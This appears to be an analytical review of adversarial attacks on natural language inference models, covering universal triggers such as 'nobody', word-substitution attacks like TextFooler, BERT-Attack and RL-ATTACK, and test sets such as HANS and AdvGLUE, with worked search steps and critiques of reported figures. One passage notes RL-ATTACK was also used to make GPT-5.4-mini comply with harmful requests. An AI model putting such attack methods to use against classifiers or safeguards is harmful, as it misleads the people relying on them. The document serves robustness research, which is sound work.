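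### Why these words work

Wallace and colleagues ranked SNLI's hypothesis words by PMI, which measures how strongly a word is associated with a label, and checked where their triggers fell in the ranking. All ten triggers aimed at contradiction were above the 97th percentile, and "nobody" ranked highest. Eight of the ten aimed at neutral were above the 98th. Only five of the ten aimed at entailment reached the 95th, and the entailment attacks mostly failed.

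Wallace and colleagues also chose words without any search, by taking those with high PMI for contradiction, and added them to entailed hypotheses. DAM's accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". An attacker who has the training data can therefore find triggers by counting words.

An attacker who has only the model can also find these triggers. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) generated nonsense pairs that ESIM confidently assigned to each label, then searched for triggers using those pairs instead of real examples. They again found the trigger "nobody". Triggers found using nonsense hypotheses alone worked about as well, which fits the view that the models had learned to associate labels with words in the hypothesis.

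The models learned this from few examples, although published figures for the frequency of "nobody" differ. Gururangan and colleagues report the word in 0.1% of SNLI's contradiction hypotheses. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) report 549,367 training examples. About 183,000 of these are contradictions, so 0.1% would be about 183 examples. But Román Jaimes counted 1,784 uses of "nobody is" alone, which is close to 1%.

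The larger count, 1,784, better fits the top rank of "nobody". Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count, so if the word appeared in 183 contradictions and nowhere else, contradiction's share would be 283/483, or 59%. "Cat" would then rank higher, with a share of about 80%, if it occurs in 1.3% of contradiction hypotheses and 85% of its uses are contradictions, as Verma and Agarwal report. With 1,784 examples, the share for "nobody" rises to 90%, so the 0.1% is probably a mistake for 1.0%. Even at 1.0%, only about one training pair in 300 contains the word.

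### Whether the word changes the right answer

In one of Verma and Agarwal's examples, the premise describes a woman in a purple shirt buying food from a street vendor, and the altered hypothesis is "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside." The hypothesis is ungrammatical, so its meaning is unclear. Readers who ignore "nobody" as a stray word will still answer "entailment", while those who take it as a garbled denial will answer "contradiction", as the model does.

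Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, take the second view. They argue that triggers on inference tasks change the meaning and that the model's new answer is correct. Their experiment used FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. Triggers meant to turn "supports" into "refutes" cut a RoBERTa model's F1 score from 0.938 to 0.060. When the search also favoured words that kept the claim similar in meaning, as scored by another model, F1 fell only to 0.702, and negations dropped from 8 of the 18 top triggers to 1.

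About a quarter of the damage remained under the extra requirement. Changed meaning may not explain all of the other three quarters, because any added constraint makes it harder to find a damaging word. The similarity score is also only a proxy for whether the label stays the same.

Unlike the negations, "championship" made DAM call 98.40% of entailment pairs neutral, and "sad" and "scared" did so for about 94%. But neutral may be the right answer. For the caption about two dogs running through a field, the hypothesis becomes "Championship there are animals outdoors." If the added word means anything, it adds a competition that the caption doesn't mention. Almost any added detail has this effect on an entailed hypothesis, which may be why "spaghetti" worked. The entailment results are the most dramatic in the experiment, but they are weak evidence that the models were wrong.

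Neutral pairs provide better evidence. The caption leaves open whether "some puppies are running to catch a stick", so reading "nobody" as a negation doesn't justify the answer "contradiction", although someone could read it as a separate claim that the scene has no people in it. That answer is harder to justify when the added word is "cats", because most captions don't rule out a cat somewhere in the scene. Yet in Arockiaraj and colleagues' test, adding "cats" cut accuracy on neutral pairs from 88.1% to 2.6%.

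The clearest mistakes are on contradiction pairs. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is false of the running dogs, and adding "joyously" leaves it false. The added word lowered the three models' accuracy by 13 to 24.5 points, and a change in the correct answer can't easily explain that drop.

Making the trigger grammatical doesn't solve the problem. Song and colleagues used a text generator to find more natural phrases, and "he was jailed" cut ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.76% to 0.06%. But few photo captions support the claim that someone was jailed, so the correct label has probably changed. Crowd workers rated the altered texts as natural 44% of the time, compared with 83% for real text, but Song and colleagues did not ask them which label was correct.

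### Why contradiction pairs resist

Wallace and colleagues suspect that word overlap explains why so few contradictions become entailments. Models tend to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise, and one fixed word can't increase the overlap with every premise. With "joyously" added, DAM labeled only 0.03% of the contradictions as entailment and 29.04% as neutral.

Overlap doesn't explain why the other 71% did not become neutral too. Part of the reason may be that neutral would be the wrong answer for them, because an unsupported detail makes an entailed hypothesis neutral but leaves a false hypothesis false. Even a perfect reader would therefore change its answer more often on entailment pairs.

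Verma and Agarwal suggest that the added word has to outweigh the many giveaway words, such as "sleeping", that contradictions already contain. The five words most closely tied to each label occur 312 times in contradictions, 128 times in neutral hypotheses and 57 times in entailments. If so, a trigger should work only on contradictions that lack such words. Attacking contradictions with and without these words separately would be an easy test, but Verma and Agarwal did not run it. Based on their counts, neutral pairs should also resist better than entailment pairs, but ELECTRA-Small lost 61 points on neutral pairs and only slightly more, 64, on entailment pairs.

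Singla and colleagues conclude the opposite, that a label with fewer artifacts is harder to attack, but their evidence is thin. The words in the nonsense they generated for contradiction had an average PMI percentile of 68, compared with 69 for neutral and 71 for entailment.

Longer triggers fit the giveaway-word account better. Song and colleagues used the 2019 search to find several words at once, and ESIM's accuracy on contradictions fell from 79.83% to 47.20% with three words and 13.44% with five. The five were "mammals tall beings interact near", which together may outweigh a "sleeping" later in the sentence. The best of 256 random five-word strings left accuracy at 53.35%, so the gradient was important in finding the stronger trigger. Accuracy was higher with eight words than with five, at 23.02%, so the search does not always find the best trigger.

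### Retraining and newer models

Verma and Agarwal also tried to remove the weakness by training ELECTRA-Small further on 6,000 SNLI examples. Half of the examples had a trigger added before the hypothesis and kept their original label.

| ELECTRA-Small's accuracy | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, before retraining | 90.23% | 86.70% | 91.06% |
| Pairs with triggers, before retraining | 25.78% | 25.76% | 83.63% |
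| Ordinary pairs, after retraining | 88.92% | 84.81% | 91.16% |
| Pairs with triggers, after retraining | 90.13% | 87.53% | 91.96% |

The retrained model did slightly better with triggers than without them, but lost one or two points on ordinary entailment and neutral pairs. Verma and Agarwal conclude that the model unlearned the spurious associations. It may instead have learned to ignore an out-of-place word at the start of a hypothesis. They did not search for new triggers against the retrained model, or test whether it still understood real sentences that begin with "Nobody".

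Arockiaraj and colleagues retrained a sentiment classifier for 100 rounds, searching for new triggers after each round. Its accuracy under attack rose from 3% to 49%, still well below the 84% it scored on ordinary reviews.

The 2019 search has little effect on small language models that answer from a prompt. Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, used that search to find four tokens to add after the prompt, and tested three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on RTE, an older entailment dataset, fell by at most 5 points. Two of the models had little room to fall, since they scored only 52% to 57% on this two-label task before the attack. The third, Qwen2-1.5B, started at 83% and lost 1 point with no examples in its prompt and 3 points with four examples. A newer search by Soor and colleagues lowered its accuracy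 by 6 and 18 points in the same two settings.

These models had not been fine-tuned on SNLI, so they had less opportunity to learn that "nobody" signals contradiction. But universal triggers do not depend on SNLI's artifacts. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) found a short text for each of ten document datasets that reversed a commercial decision model's answers on an average of 43% of new documents. The texts did not mention the subject of the question.

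## Replacing words in a single pair

An attacker who edits each pair separately can choose different words for each one. Jin and colleagues' TextFooler attack usually replaces one or two words of a hypothesis with near-synonyms, and in 2019 it cut BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 89.4% to 4.0%. But a near-synonym can change the correct label. When other researchers restricted the same search to close synonyms, its success rate on SNLI pairs fell from 95% to 7%.

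### How the search works

TextFooler needs only the probability that the model gives to each label. It works through a hypothesis in four steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. The fall is the word's importance score.
2. Take the most important word and propose substitutes for it.
3. Discard substitutes that seem to change the grammar or the meaning.
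4. Submit the hypothesis with each remaining substitute. If any of them changes the model's answer, stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and go on to the next word.

If deleting a word changes the model's answer, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the score. It never replaces very common words such as "the" and "is".

One of Jin and colleagues' successful attacks on BERT used the premise "A child with wet hair is holding a butterfly decorated beach ball" and the hypothesis "The child is at the beach." The pair is neutral, because a child with wet hair and a beach ball could instead be at a pool. TextFooler made the swaps below, but the probabilities are invented to show the steps.

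| Word deleted | Neutral | Entailment | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 80% | 15% | |
| child | 65% | 30% | 15 |
| beach | 35% | 60% | 45 + 45 = 90 |

"Beach" has the higher score, so TextFooler replaces it first. Suppose "shore" lowers the probability of "neutral" to 55% and the other substitutes lower it less. BERT still predicts "neutral", so TextFooler keeps "shore" and moves on to "child". Replacing "child" with "youngster" lowers the probability of "neutral" to 40% and raises that of "entailment" to 55%. This changes BERT's prediction, so the search ends with "The youngster is at the shore." If several substitutes had changed the prediction, TextFooler would have picked the one that left the sentence most similar to the original.

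The attack's success depends heavily on which words it replaces. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell only to 59.2%.

### Where the substitutes come from

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma et al., 2018) attacked SNLI a year before TextFooler, and *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma et al., 2020) followed a year after it. The three attacks differ mainly in how they find replacement words.

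| | Alzantot and colleagues | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks words to replace | At random, favouring words with many near neighbours | By importance, deleting each word | By importance, masking each word |
| Proposes | The 8 nearest words in a table of word vectors | Up to 50 nearest words in a similar table | The words BERT finds most likely in that position |
| Filters by | Fit with the neighbouring words | Part of speech and sentence similarity | Sentence similarity |
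| Searches | Many edited versions at once | One word after another | One word after another |

Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors, so an ordinary table of word vectors can place "hot" close to "cold". The first two attacks therefore use "counter-fitted" vectors, which other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. But each word still has only one vector, whatever sentence it appears in. TextFooler once replaced "shows" with "testify", which gave "One man testify the ransom money to the other."

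BERT-Attack avoids some of these errors by using BERT itself to suggest words that fit the sentence. It leaves the original word visible to BERT, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would be just as good a guess. BERT still does not distinguish synonyms from opposites. Li and colleagues used a dictionary to remove opposites when they attacked sentiment classifiers, but they describe no such filter for NLI.

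Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that keeps 60 edited versions of the hypothesis at a time. It scores each version by the probability the model gives to the attacker's chosen wrong label. It then picks pairs of versions, favouring those with high scores, and builds a new version from each pair by taking each word from one or the other at random. It replaces one more word in each new version and repeats the process for up to 20 rounds. This can find two swaps that work together even if neither would help much alone. A simpler search that made one swap after another had no success on SNLI when it could change at most 25% of the words.

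The genetic attack succeeded on 70% of 500 SNLI pairs that the model had labelled correctly. Its goal was harder than TextFooler's, because it had to turn entailment into contradiction or the reverse, while any wrong label counts as a success for TextFooler. But the model it attacked was weaker, with 83% accuracy, and ignored word order because it added up the word vectors of each sentence.

### What the attacks did to BERT

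Li and colleagues ran all three attacks on BERT. The table also includes RL-ATTACK, the 2026 attack by Chen and colleagues. A separate language model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, produces one vector for the text before the edit and one for the text after it, and similarity is the cosine similarity between them. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

| Test set | Attack on the hypothesis | BERT's post-attack accuracy | Queries | Words changed | Similarity |
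|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (89.4% before attack) | Genetic | 14.7% | 613 | 20.8% | not reported |
| | TextFooler | 4.0% | 60 | 18.5% | 0.45 |
| | BERT-Attack | 7.4% | 16 | 12.4% | 0.40 |
| | RL-ATTACK | 2.03% | 13 | 5.1%* | 0.65* |
| MNLI matched (85.1%) | Genetic | 21.8% | 692 | 18.2% | not reported |
| | TextFooler | 9.6% | 78 | 15.2% | 0.57 |
| | BERT-Attack | 7.9% | 19 | 8.8% | 0.55 |
| | RL-ATTACK | 0.90% | 15 | 3.2%* | 0.70* |
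| MNLI mismatched (82.1%) | Genetic | 20.9% | 737 | 19.0% | not reported |
| | TextFooler | 8.3% | 86 | 14.6% | 0.58 |
| | BERT-Attack | 7.0% | 24 | 8.0% | 0.53 |
| | RL-ATTACK | 0.80% | 16 | 3.0%* | 0.73* |

*Probably measured over the premise and hypothesis together, as explained below.

BERT was more accurate than the older models InferSent and ESIM on ordinary pairs but hardly more robust. TextFooler reduced accuracy on SNLI to 4.0% for BERT, 3.5% for InferSent and 5.1% for ESIM. On MNLI, BERT's accuracy under attack was 2.9 points higher than InferSent's on the matched set and 1.4 points higher on the mismatched set.

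Edits that fool one model often fail on another. Jin and colleagues tested ESIM on the edited SNLI pairs that had fooled BERT, and it labelled 54.6% of them correctly. An attacker who can't query the target model, and has to develop edits against a different one, would therefore lose about half of the successes.

### An attacker that learns from its target

The three older attacks use the same pool of substitutes for every target model, while RL-ATTACK learns which substitutes work on a particular target. RL-ATTACK is a BERT model that outputs candidate replacement tokens, including whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Chen and colleagues train only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters.

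During training, the attacker replaces tokens at random positions and submits the edited pair to the target. It then receives a reward:

r = α × (fall in the correct label's probability) + (1 − α) × (similarity to the original)

Training makes a replacement more likely if its reward is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a replacement lowers the probability of the correct label from 90% to 40% and leaves a similarity of 0.6. With α at 0.5, the reward is 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55. With α at 1, the reward is 0.50, even if the new word is unrelated to the old one.

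Chen and colleagues set α to 1 for all their NLI experiments, so the attacker got no credit for preserving the meaning. They also didn't check grammar, so one edited hypothesis could end in "those peopleg". The attacker ranks tokens by importance, much as TextFooler does, then tries up to 40 replacements at each of the three most important positions.

Most of the drop in accuracy does not depend on the training. With an ordinary BERT model suggesting replacements, the same search cut the target's accuracy to 5.73% on SNLI, 3.00% on matched MNLI and 2.10% on mismatched MNLI. Training lowered these figures by another 3.7, 2.1 and 1.3 points.

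RL-ATTACK's low share of changed words is probably not comparable with the other attacks' figures. Changing one word of an eight-word hypothesis changes 12.5% of it, so an attack that succeeds on nearly every SNLI pair can't change an average of only 5.1% of the hypothesis. The figure makes sense if Chen and colleagues divided by the combined length of the premise and hypothesis, about 26 words on SNLI and 32 on matched MNLI. The attack would then have changed slightly more than one word per pair on both datasets. If they also calculated similarity over both sentences, the unchanged premise would have raised the similarity score.

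Some of Chen and colleagues' figures for older attacks also differ from the originals. They list BERT-Attack at 5.73% on SNLI, where Li and colleagues reported 7.4%. Their own untrained attacker has the same 5.73% score, which suggests a copying error. For mismatched MNLI, they give BERT-Attack's share of changed words as 4.6% instead of 8.0%. Both errors make BERT-Attack look better than it was, so they don't inflate RL-ATTACK's lead. The TextFooler figures match the originals.

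The four label-only attacks in the comparison all reduce the model to the same accuracy on each test set: 1.3% on SNLI, 2.9% on matched MNLI and 1.7% on mismatched MNLI. This could happen without a mistake. Such attacks often start with a heavily altered sentence that already fools the model and then undo as many changes as possible, so methods with the same starting point would fail on the same pairs. But a shared starting point would not explain why two of the four, SSPAttack and HQA-Attack, also have identical similarity scores and change almost the same share of words.

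All these NLI experiments targeted BERT, a model from 2018. Chen and colleagues also attacked newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, but only to make them comply with harmful requests, so those results don't show how well a newer model would resist attacks on SNLI or MNLI.

### Why changing the hypothesis does more damage

Li and colleagues also attacked the premises, which few others have done. Both attacks did less damage there.

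| BERT's post-attack accuracy | Hypothesis changed | Premise changed |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, SNLI | 4.0% | 20.8% |
| TextFooler, MNLI matched | 9.6% | 25.3% |
| TextFooler, MNLI mismatched | 8.3% | 22.9% |
| BERT-Attack, SNLI | 7.4% | 16.1% |
| BERT-Attack, MNLI matched | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| BERT-Attack, MNLI mismatched | 7.0% | 13.7% |

TextFooler also needed more word changes and queries to attack premises than hypotheses. On SNLI, it changed about six words of an 18-word premise and one or two of an eight-word hypothesis, using 142 queries for the premise and 60 for the hypothesis.

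One likely reason is that more of the hypothesis affects the answer. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" because it mentions dogs and a field. The number of dogs and what they are doing don't matter, so an attacker gains little by changing "two" or "running". Replacing either "animals" or "outdoors" in the hypothesis changes what the premise has to support.

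Annotation artifacts are another likely reason. A swap in the hypothesis can remove a clue to the correct label or add a clue to a wrong one. Li and colleagues tested neither explanation. They could have compared pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets right with pairs it gets wrong. If artifacts are the cause, the gap between hypothesis swaps and premise swaps should be wider on the pairs the model gets right.

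### Whether the correct label survives

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a word swap that looks harmless can change the correct label. In their example, the premise is "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis is "a kid is running". Changing the hypothesis to "a girl is running" changes the label from entailment to neutral. The same swap in the premise would preserve the entailment, since a girl is still a kid. The attacks in the next section use logical rules of this sort to work out the new label.

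To measure how often TextFooler changed the correct label, Jin and colleagues had two people label a mixture of original and attacked sentences, including 100 attacked SNLI pairs. The labels for the two versions agreed 85% of the time. Part of the remaining 15% is ordinary disagreement, because even on unaltered SNLI pairs a single annotator's label matches the official one only 89% of the time. Even if BERT's new answer were correct for all of that 15%, its accuracy on SNLI after the attack would be about 17% instead of 4%, which suggests that most of the drop in accuracy comes from real errors by BERT.

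BERT-Attack did worse in a similar test. Three people labelled 100 original MNLI examples and 100 attacked ones, and their majority answer matched the official label for 90% of the originals but only 70% of the attacked examples. Li and colleagues suggest that the two sentences of an MNLI pair often share words, and that changing a shared word makes the pair hard for people to judge. That is a reason to doubt the official label, because the change may have removed the connection between the sentences.

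Sometimes the official label was doubtful even before the attack. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the premise is "Some rooms have balconies" and the hypothesis is that all of the rooms have them. The official label is contradiction, because "some" usually suggests "not all". BERT-Attack changed "some" to "many", and the model's answer changed to neutral. In strict logic, neutral is correct for both versions, because "some" and "many" are both compatible with "all". The model was inconsistent, but its answer after the attack is at least as defensible as its original one.

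Other swaps clearly leave the correct label unchanged. Alzantot and colleagues give a premise about a man and a woman in front of a Christmas tree, with the hypothesis "Two people talk loudly in front of a cactus." Their attack changed "people talk" to "humans chitchat", and the model's answer changed from contradiction to entailment. The correct answer is still contradiction, because a Christmas tree is not a cactus. In another example, a girl in shorts is fishing at a pond, and the hypothesis says that a girl in a dress "looks off a cliff". Changing "dress" to "skirt" and "cliff" to "ravine" again produced the answer "entailment". Both answers are plainly wrong, but Alzantot and colleagues did not check how typical such errors were. Their human study covered only film reviews.

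The similarity scores are little help in separating the two kinds of case, because the encoder is unreliable on short sentences. Jin and colleagues found that an attack's average score on NLI pairs followed the share of words it changed almost exactly, with an R² of 0.97. Even scores as low as 0.40 to 0.58 may therefore mean only that the hypothesis was short, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the label is the same.

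TextFooler's similarity filter also had very little effect on SNLI. When Jin and colleagues removed it, BERT's post-attack accuracy fell from 4.0% to 3.6% and the average similarity fell from 0.45 to 0.44. These small changes suggest that the filter was not rejecting many bad substitutes.

Readers can probably recover the original sentence from a misspelling like RL-ATTACK's "peopleg", so that edit leaves the label unchanged. But an attacker free to choose any token could also replace "animals" with "cars". Chen and colleagues report no human check of their edited pairs, so it is unclear how many of the successes behind the 2.03% are misspellings and how many change the meaning.

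### Allowing only close synonyms

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested whether TextFooler would still succeed if its substitutes had to mean the same as the original words. They first asked people to rate how strongly they agreed that the attack's changes to film and business reviews preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, close to "not sure".

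This is a harsher verdict than in Jin and colleagues' own study, where judges gave the attacked SNLI sentences 0.86 out of 1 for similarity. Morris and colleagues think the wording of the question explains such differences. People tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ, as in "Betty lives in Germany" and "Betty dies in Germany".

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters. They set the new thresholds at levels where human raters agreed, on average, that a change preserved the meaning. Replacement words needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, where Jin and colleagues had required 0.7. The whole sentence needed a similarity of at least 0.98, measured with a different encoder from TextFooler's. A grammar checker rejected any edit that introduced an error. TextFooler's edits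 had introduced grammatical errors in 26.7% of SNLI pairs and 20.1% of MNLI pairs.

| Attack success rate on BERT | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| With all three stricter filters | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Without the stricter word threshold | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Without the stricter sentence threshold | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Without the grammar checker | 9.0% | 15.4% |

If BERT starts with 89.4% accuracy on SNLI and an attack flips 7.2% of its correct answers, its accuracy falls to about 83%. The equivalent accuracy on matched MNLI is about 73%.

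In the last three rows, allowing bad grammar again raised TextFooler's success rate by at most two points, while allowing more distant words raised it by more than 60 points on both datasets. The attack therefore depended mostly on replacing words with others that people would not accept as synonyms.

The stricter filters eliminated about 92% of TextFooler's successes on SNLI, but some of those may have been valid, because a strict threshold also rejects good substitutes. In Jin and colleagues' example, replacing "child" with "youngster" and "beach" with "shore" leaves the label unchanged, but the two swaps together might well fail a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.98, especially in a six-word sentence. Two words can also differ in meaning without affecting the label, as "skirt" and "dress" do when the girl is wearing shorts.

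The strict results may also include some invalid successes. Morris and colleagues set the sentence threshold using reviews and did not ask anyone to judge the NLI pairs. In a review, "kid" and "girl" may be close enough, but an entailment can depend on the difference. The 7.2% and 14.8% could therefore be too high or too low as estimates of what close synonyms can do.

A better search would probably not raise the success rate much. When Morris and colleagues combined the strict filters with Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm on film reviews, the success rate rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%, although the number of queries rose from 27 to more than 4,400.

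### Asking people to check the edited pairs

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested edited pairs more directly by showing them to people. They applied 14 kinds of attack to five tasks from the GLUE test suite and kept only the results that passed a series of checks. The resulting dataset, usually called AdvGLUE, includes 1,864 test pairs based on MNLI.

The word-replacement attacks targeted BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models on 1,000 MNLI pairs. An edit first had to make all three targets misclassify the pair while changing no more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining pair, which stayed in the collection only if at least four of them chose the original label.

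The table shows what happened to successful MNLI edits from three of the attacks. The third, TextBugger, mostly introduces misspellings.

| Share of successful edits | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not fool all three targets | 43.2% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Changed too many words | 45.9% | 38.6% | 37.7% |
| Annotators disagreed | 6.4% | 9.8% | 5.5% |
| Annotators chose another label | 2.1% | 5.9% | 1.3% |
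| Passed every check | 2.5% | 3.9% | 12.9% |

As a result, TextFooler's success rate on MNLI dropped from 61.5% to 1.55%, and BERT-Attack's from 65.0% to 2.58%. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that around 90% of attacked examples either changed the meaning or misled people too. Their breakdown doesn't support this for MNLI, because the two automatic checks removed about 81% of the edits from the five word-level attacks before anyone read them, and an edit that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still be a valid attack on BERT.

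The pass rate among the edits that people read is a fairer measure. About 22% of TextFooler's edits passed, 20% of BERT-Attack's and 65% of TextBugger's. The standard was demanding, and some ordinary MNLI pairs would fail it too. When Wang and colleagues tested their annotators on 100 unaltered pairs, the majority vote matched the official label for only 85. But the same standard applied to all three attacks, so it can't explain why misspellings passed about three times as often as replaced words. Readers can usually recover "matching" from "mathcing", but not an original word from its replacement.

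These pass rates give a second rough estimate of how often the attack truly succeeds. If 22% of all TextFooler's successes on MNLI were valid, its success rate would be about 14% instead of 61.5%, close to the 14.8% that Morris and colleagues obtained by a different method. The agreement may be partly luck, because the edits that people read were not a random sample. The limit on changed words favoured valid edits. The requirement to fool all three models may have favoured invalid ones, since an edit that changes the correct label should change every good model's answer.

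Both estimates are much lower than the one from Jin and colleagues' study, in which people gave the same label to 85% of attacked SNLI pairs. The difference may come from the datasets, the people or the rules for counting a label as preserved. Jin and colleagues used two university-educated volunteers per task, while Wang and colleagues required four votes out of five. The stricter checks suggest that swapping words without changing the correct label makes BERT mislabel about one pair in seven on MNLI and fewer on SNLI. This is still a weakness, since such swaps should make no difference, but it is far from the near-total failure in the original results.

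Wang and colleagues then tested six models on the finished collection. The table gives accuracy on the matched and mismatched parts of MNLI.

| Model | Ordinary MNLI | AdvGLUE's MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 85.8% / 85.6% | 28.7% / 27.1% |
| ELECTRA-large | 90.7% (one figure reported) | 14.6% / 20.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.7% / 89.9% | 50.8% / 39.6% |
| T5-large | 89.0% / 89.2% | 48.4% / 39.0% |
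| ALBERT-XXLarge | 89.3% / 89.9% | 51.8% / 44.2% |
| DeBERTa-large | 91.0% / 90.9% | 58.4% / 52.5% |

The word-level pairs were selected because they had already fooled versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which partly explains those two models' low scores. The scores therefore do not measure how often an attack succeeds. ELECTRA scored lower than both, which is more surprising because Wang and colleagues did not use it to select the pairs.

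Fewer than half of the MNLI pairs, 874 of 1,864, come from word-level attacks. The rest include paraphrases, hypotheses with "and true is true" added at the end, arithmetic problems and pairs that people wrote to fool a model. A model's overall score is therefore a poor measure of its resistance to synonyms. People found the filtered pairs fairly easy, and single annotators matched the majority label 89% of the time, though this figure could not have been below 80% because the filter kept only pairs on which at least four of five annotators agreed.

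## Attacks that use grammar and logic

"The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors." The same is true for other people and nearly any other verb ("met" is an exception), because the label depends on the grammar. An attacker who builds pairs with such a rule therefore knows the correct label in advance. Word-replacement attacks were weaker in this respect because they relied on a similarity score to preserve the label.

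### Hypotheses made from the premise's own words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that models trained on MNLI answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. They distinguished three versions of this shortcut, each a special case of the one before, and built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) from sentence pairs for which these shortcuts give either right or wrong answers.

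| Shortcut | The premise supposedly entails | Pair that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

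Training on MNLI does little to prevent a model from learning these shortcuts. The training set has 2,158 pairs that fit the overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can classify those pairs correctly with a separate rule about missing negations and still use the shortcut elsewhere.

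HANS has 30 templates with 1,000 pairs each, and half of the templates produce entailments. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd, like "The book read the student." They merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single "non-entailment" label because the line between the two is often unclear. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, but suggests that he did not.

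| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed pairs | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Random guessing would score 50%. SPINN, which is given each sentence's grammatical structure, did slightly better than DAM and ESIM on the pairs that break the shortcuts. BERT failed on every pair that swaps subject and object, like the example with the doctors and the lawyer. Earlier work had shown that BERT handles other tasks that depend on identifying a verb's subject, so McCoy and colleagues put most of the blame on the training data.

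To test this, they added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to MNLI and retrained the models. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. But it could have memorised the templates, so they also retrained it with some templates held back. Its accuracy on held-back non-entailments such as "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" and "The lawyer saw the banker" rose from 22% to 98%. But its accuracy on held-back entailments of the same shape, with "remembered that" in place of "said that", fell from 99% to 43%, because BERT had partly switched from predicting entailment for pairs of this shape to predicting non-entailment.

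### One word changed

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, tested word meaning instead of grammar. They took premises from SNLI's training set and changed one word or short phrase to make each hypothesis. Substituting a synonym or a broader term gives an entailment, while substituting an opposite or another member of the same category gives a contradiction, as when "saxophone" becomes "electric guitar" in "The man is holding a saxophone." After three crowd workers checked each pair, 8,193 pairs remained. The new pairs were easier for people than SNLI's, with estimated human accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%.

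They were harder for the models. ESIM's accuracy fell from 87.9% on SNLI to 65.6%, and DAM's from 84.7% to 51.9%. ESIM did well on colours (96.1%) and badly on planets (3.3%), which SNLI's captions rarely mention. How often the two swapped words had appeared together in training contradictions made a large difference:

| Training contradictions with the same two words | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
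|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM's accuracy | 40.2% | 70.6% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

ESIM had apparently learned individual pairs of incompatible words. KIM, a version of ESIM with access to the dictionary database WordNet, scored 83.5%.

These scores need a different baseline from SNLI's, because 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4% and beat KIM. This makes high scores on the test less impressive and ESIM's result look worse, since ESIM must have had a strong bias toward "entailment" when the sentences were nearly identical. Many of the labels also depend on the assumption that the premise mentions everything important in the scene, because otherwise the man could be holding both a saxophone and a guitar.

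### Adding something that is always true

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) examined 100 errors by a leading MNLI model and attributed 29% to the amount of word overlap and 13% to negation words such as "not". They then automatically generated tests for these and other weaknesses.

Three of the tests add to one of the two sentences a statement T that is always true. This can't change the label, because for any sentence h, "h and T" is true in exactly the same situations as h. The other tests change a word or number.

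| Test | Change | Accuracy of six models, matched set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI | None | 64–74% |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 47–58% |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 40–52% |
| Length | "and true is true" added to the premise five times | 48–64% |
| Spelling | One misspelled word in the hypothesis | 51–68% |
| Antonyms | "I love the Cinderella story" / "I hate the Cinderella story" | 6–36% |
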